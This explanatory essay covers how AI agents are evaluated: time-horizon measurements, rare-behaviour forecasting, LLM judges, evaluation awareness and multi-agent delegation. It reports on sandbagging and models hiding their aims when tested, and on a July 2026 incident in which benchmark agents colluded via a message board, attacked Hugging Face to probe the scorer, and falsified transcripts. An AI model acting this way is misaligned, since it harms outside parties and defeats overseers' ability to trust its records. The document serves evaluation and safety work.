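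GPT-5 isn't unusual in this. Ruiqi Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that when METR ran a model on a task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A tester therefore gets much less information from the sixth run of a task than from the first run of a new one, although repeating a task is still the only way to discover that the outcomes agree.

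### Longer and messier tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had already described the causes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the time humans would need for the long ones is more often a guess. The best models also now complete most of the suite, and once a model passes nearly every task, the results can't show how long its horizon is. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

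The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty, even for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

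METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were still weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

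Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is seldom true of work in a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents performed on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share they completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

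Ord's original model fits these figures badly too. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21% and 23% to 5%. The observed rates were 35% and 13%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this gap, and OpenAI's breakdown by kind of task suggests that the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of evidence to dispute the popular reading of METR's chart. He argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of task agents can handle in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. In October its agents still completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model it tested in February. Support for the second claim is less clear. OpenAI's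 agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so by that comparison the length they could manage more than doubled in seven months. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do its work will learn more from testing it on a sample of that work than from either chart.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Success rates of 50% or 80% are easy to measure, but a language model's dangerous replies, like a taxi fleet's rarest failures, may appear only after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tries to forecast such replies before any occur.

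The method begins with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a chance of one in 100,000 may return a harmless reply every time a tester tries it. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a given reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words. They then extrapolate from the highest values in the sample using extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

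For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives these results:

| Elicitation probability above | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

With one reply to each query, the chance of seeing the behaviour at all in the test is under 0.1%. Queries that are ten times as likely to produce the behaviour are ten times as rare. If that pattern continues, a million queries can be forecast to include about one with a 1 in 10 chance of producing the behaviour, and the whole million to produce it once or twice.

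The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the pattern, which testers have to estimate from a few extreme queries. If a tenfold rise reduced the number of queries by a factor of 6, the worst of a million queries would have a chance of about 70%, compared with about 2% for a factor of 18. The Anthropic study lists improvements that developers could make, including uncertainty estimates and a check of how well the extreme-value curve fits.

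Forecasting also assumes that the test queries resemble later ones. The study suggests drawing them from past usage or a small trial release, since past queries may be representative for many kinds of risk. The alternative, an automated search for failures, can find queries that no user would send and miss common dangers, as it can with driverless cars. Forecasts and searches make different assumptions, so developers benefit from using both.

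The probability of harm is harder to calculate for agents. A harmful reply may be one of a few predictable sentences, but an agent can delete the wrong files through so many sequences of tool calls that testers can't add up their probabilities directly. Testers then have to run each task many times, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Models that test other models

People take too long to read thousands of lengthy transcripts, so developers increasingly give the work to language models. In automated auditing, one model plays the user and invents the results of the tool calls, the system under test responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. A developer can produce 100,000 such conversations from a list of situations to explore.

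The judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the failures. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 10 of the 100,000 conversations, and the judge recognises 90% of real cases but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags about 1,009 conversations, of which nine are real. People can read 1,009 transcripts, so the judge is still useful for finding examples. It is much less useful for estimating a rate. The usual correction is

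true rate = (f − a) / (s − a)

where f is the share of conversations flagged, a is the judge's false-alarm rate and s is the share of real cases it recognises. With the figures above, the answer is 1 in 10,000. If the testers believe that a is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the answer is 12 times too high.

To check a judge, people score a sample of the same conversations without seeing its verdicts. Scoring flagged conversations reveals false alarms fairly quickly, but missed cases are harder to find. If people read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed cases, the 3/r rule shows only that the judge misses fewer than one case per thousand conversations. That limit allows 99 missed cases even when there were only 10 real ones in total. Testers can instead insert conversations with known misbehaviour and count how many the judge catches, much as they stage dangers to test a runtime monitor.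 However, the inserted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

METR uses both people and models to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a score. This is practical with about 1,000 runs per model.

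The November update gives reasons for caution about handing more of the testing to models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. These tasks differ from deciding whether an agent deleted a file without permission, but many audit verdicts also require judgement, such as whether the agent should have asked first. Simulated conversations are a search for failures, so the share that go wrong is not a failure rate.

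### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model can behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually easy opportunity to cheat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult in practice. A model that can tell when it is being tested may sandbag (understate its dangerous abilities) or conceal that its aims differ from those its developers intended.

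This undermines the arithmetic of failure-free tests. Suppose an agent recognises a share c of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate r otherwise. The rate that testers observe is

(1 − c) · r

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, testers need 30/r clean runs instead of 3/r to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in service is below r. If it recognises them all, no number of runs is enough. Testers seldom know c, the share of tests the agent recognises, and they can't establish it by asking the model, because its answer may depend on the same signs it uses to recognise tests.

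More realistic tests and tests built from real past requests help keep agents from recognising that they are being tested. In silent running, which suits some agents, the agent proposes actions on live work while a person does the work as usual. Testers can also give an agent the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. A difference is evidence that the agent recognised the test, but finding no difference may only mean that it recognised both versions as tests.

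Systems do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In the largest documented failure among AI agents so far, the agents directed their misconduct at the test.

### Work that agents assign to each other

An agent that leads a project may split it into ten parts and give each to another agent. If each part independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole project has a 60% chance. If the lead agent catches 80% of the failures and has a fresh copy redo each of those parts once, the project's chance rises to 89%. This assumes that the fresh copy also has a 95% chance of success. If the part is a kind of task that the model always fails, as a third of the two-hour tasks were for GPT-5, the fresh copy fails too.

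Parts that work separately can also fail to work together. One agent might change a file to list dates with the day first while another writes a program that expects the month first, and both would pass their own tests. A contract between them would have stated the format, but agents usually assign work in ordinary sentences, which leave most assumptions unstated. The lead agent may also divide the work differently next time, so testers have no fixed set of interfaces to examine. They can instead require every assignment to include certain things, for example what the receiving agent may change and how the result will be checked, and then test whether agents still meet these requirements when the work is delegated two or three more times.

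### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on a cybersecurity benchmark, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software set up for the purpose. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

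Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board on a system the agents shared. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack, which began on 11 July. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

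The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed parts on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Together, the agents reached intermediate goals that none could have reached alone.

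Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a channel to the others. In a test of 100 agents, the chance that any of them opens one is 1%, and an agent tested alone would get no answer. Among 20,000 agents, the chance is 86%. Once one agent opens a channel, the agents are no longer independent, because the channel changes the situation of every agent that finds it. Failures between copies of a driverless taxi grow with the number of times the copies meet, whereas here one rare event made the meetings possible.

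The incident also shows that agents can recognise a rule without following it. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it lay outside their assigned tasks. They might well have answered correctly if a test had asked whether attacking an outside company was permitted. Waymo's cars similarly detected the floodwater but drove on.

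The records were also not fully reliable. The agents worked on ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, though all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its actions has the same weakness as a checker that shares the planner's perception, so it needs a log that the agent cannot write to.

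Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators state that no removals were important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs, and establish whether copies of a model colluded. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

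### Principles for agents, and methods that already exist

The Singapore Consensus appeared the same month. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, three of which correspond closely to the problems of testing. "Validated deployment" covers the evidence needed before release, "multi-agent stability" covers how agents behave in groups, and "runtime assurance" covers the safeguards that operate while an agent is working.

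Casper and Mindermann describe some of the practices behind the ten principles as well established, with tools that work together across companies, but say that research on multi-agent systems is still under way. Their priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together, monitoring of groups of deployed agents, and ways for people to verify oversight they have delegated to other AI systems. The last of these applies directly to automated auditing and to the investigation at OpenAI.

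The same document cautions against treating every failure as a research problem. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. The meeting took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so this was not a judgment of that case, but much of the case fits. The agents shared a system that, as far as the investigators could tell, was not designed to keep its users apart. A security review could have found that before the test. Trying to solve a sample of the tasks by hand might also have exposed some of the impossible ones, although it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness in a program is exploitable.

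A runtime monitor could also have checked the simple rule that agents meant to work alone exchange no messages. Nobody can write a complete specification of good behaviour for an agent, but this rule is precise enough for a short program to enforce wherever engineers can observe the traffic. The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack began.
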